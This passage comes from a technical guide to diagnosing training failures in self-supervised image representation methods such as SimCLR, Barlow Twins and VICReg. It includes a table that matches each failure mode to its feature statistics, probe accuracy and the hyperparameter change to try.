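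- **Agreement between views.** Use the cross-view correlation of each feature, on training images and on new ones. If the features hardly vary, use the squared distance instead.
- **Probe accuracy.** Test more than one dataset where possible, because the probe can fail too. When Garrido and colleagues raised SimCLR's weight decay from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 32.3% on ImageNet but only from 39.1% to 38.7% on iNaturalist. The encoder was evidently still good. Strong weight decay may have shrunk its features so much that the ImageNet probe learned too slowly.

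Italicized entries in the table below are based on reasoning or calculation, and the others on at least one experiment. A dash means the evidence is inconclusive. The pattern for loss of invariance comes mainly from the network trained on video and sound with SIGReg, which had one run per setting. For Barlow Twins and VICReg, the pattern is still a prediction.

| Failure | Feature standard deviation | Effective rank, before / after projector | Agreement between views | Probe accuracy | Change to try |
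|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | Near 0 | – / *unreliable* | Perfect | Low, often above chance | Raise the variance weight |
| Dimensional collapse | Normal | Can stay high / low | High | About 4 to 14 points lower | Raise the redundancy weight |
| Shrinking under a covariance penalty | *Below target, above 0* | *Unchanged / high* | *High* | *Nearly unchanged* | *Lower the covariance weight or raise the variance weight* |
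| Loss of invariance | Normal | – / *high, but any value in Barlow Twins* | Low | Falls, sometimes to chance | Lower the redundancy weight or raise the invariance weight |
| Projector meets the penalty by itself | *Normal* | *Low / high* | *High* | Flat as the weight rises | *Keep the weight as it is* |
| More decorrelation than the task needs | – | – / high | – | Steady on familiar data, lower on some new tasks | Lower the covariance weight |
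| Overfitting | – | – | *High on training images, lower on new ones* | Rises, then falls | Keep the weights and blend images |
| Features follow position, not content | Normal overall, small at any one position | Rises / no projector | *High* | Falls during training | Keep the weights and change the mask |
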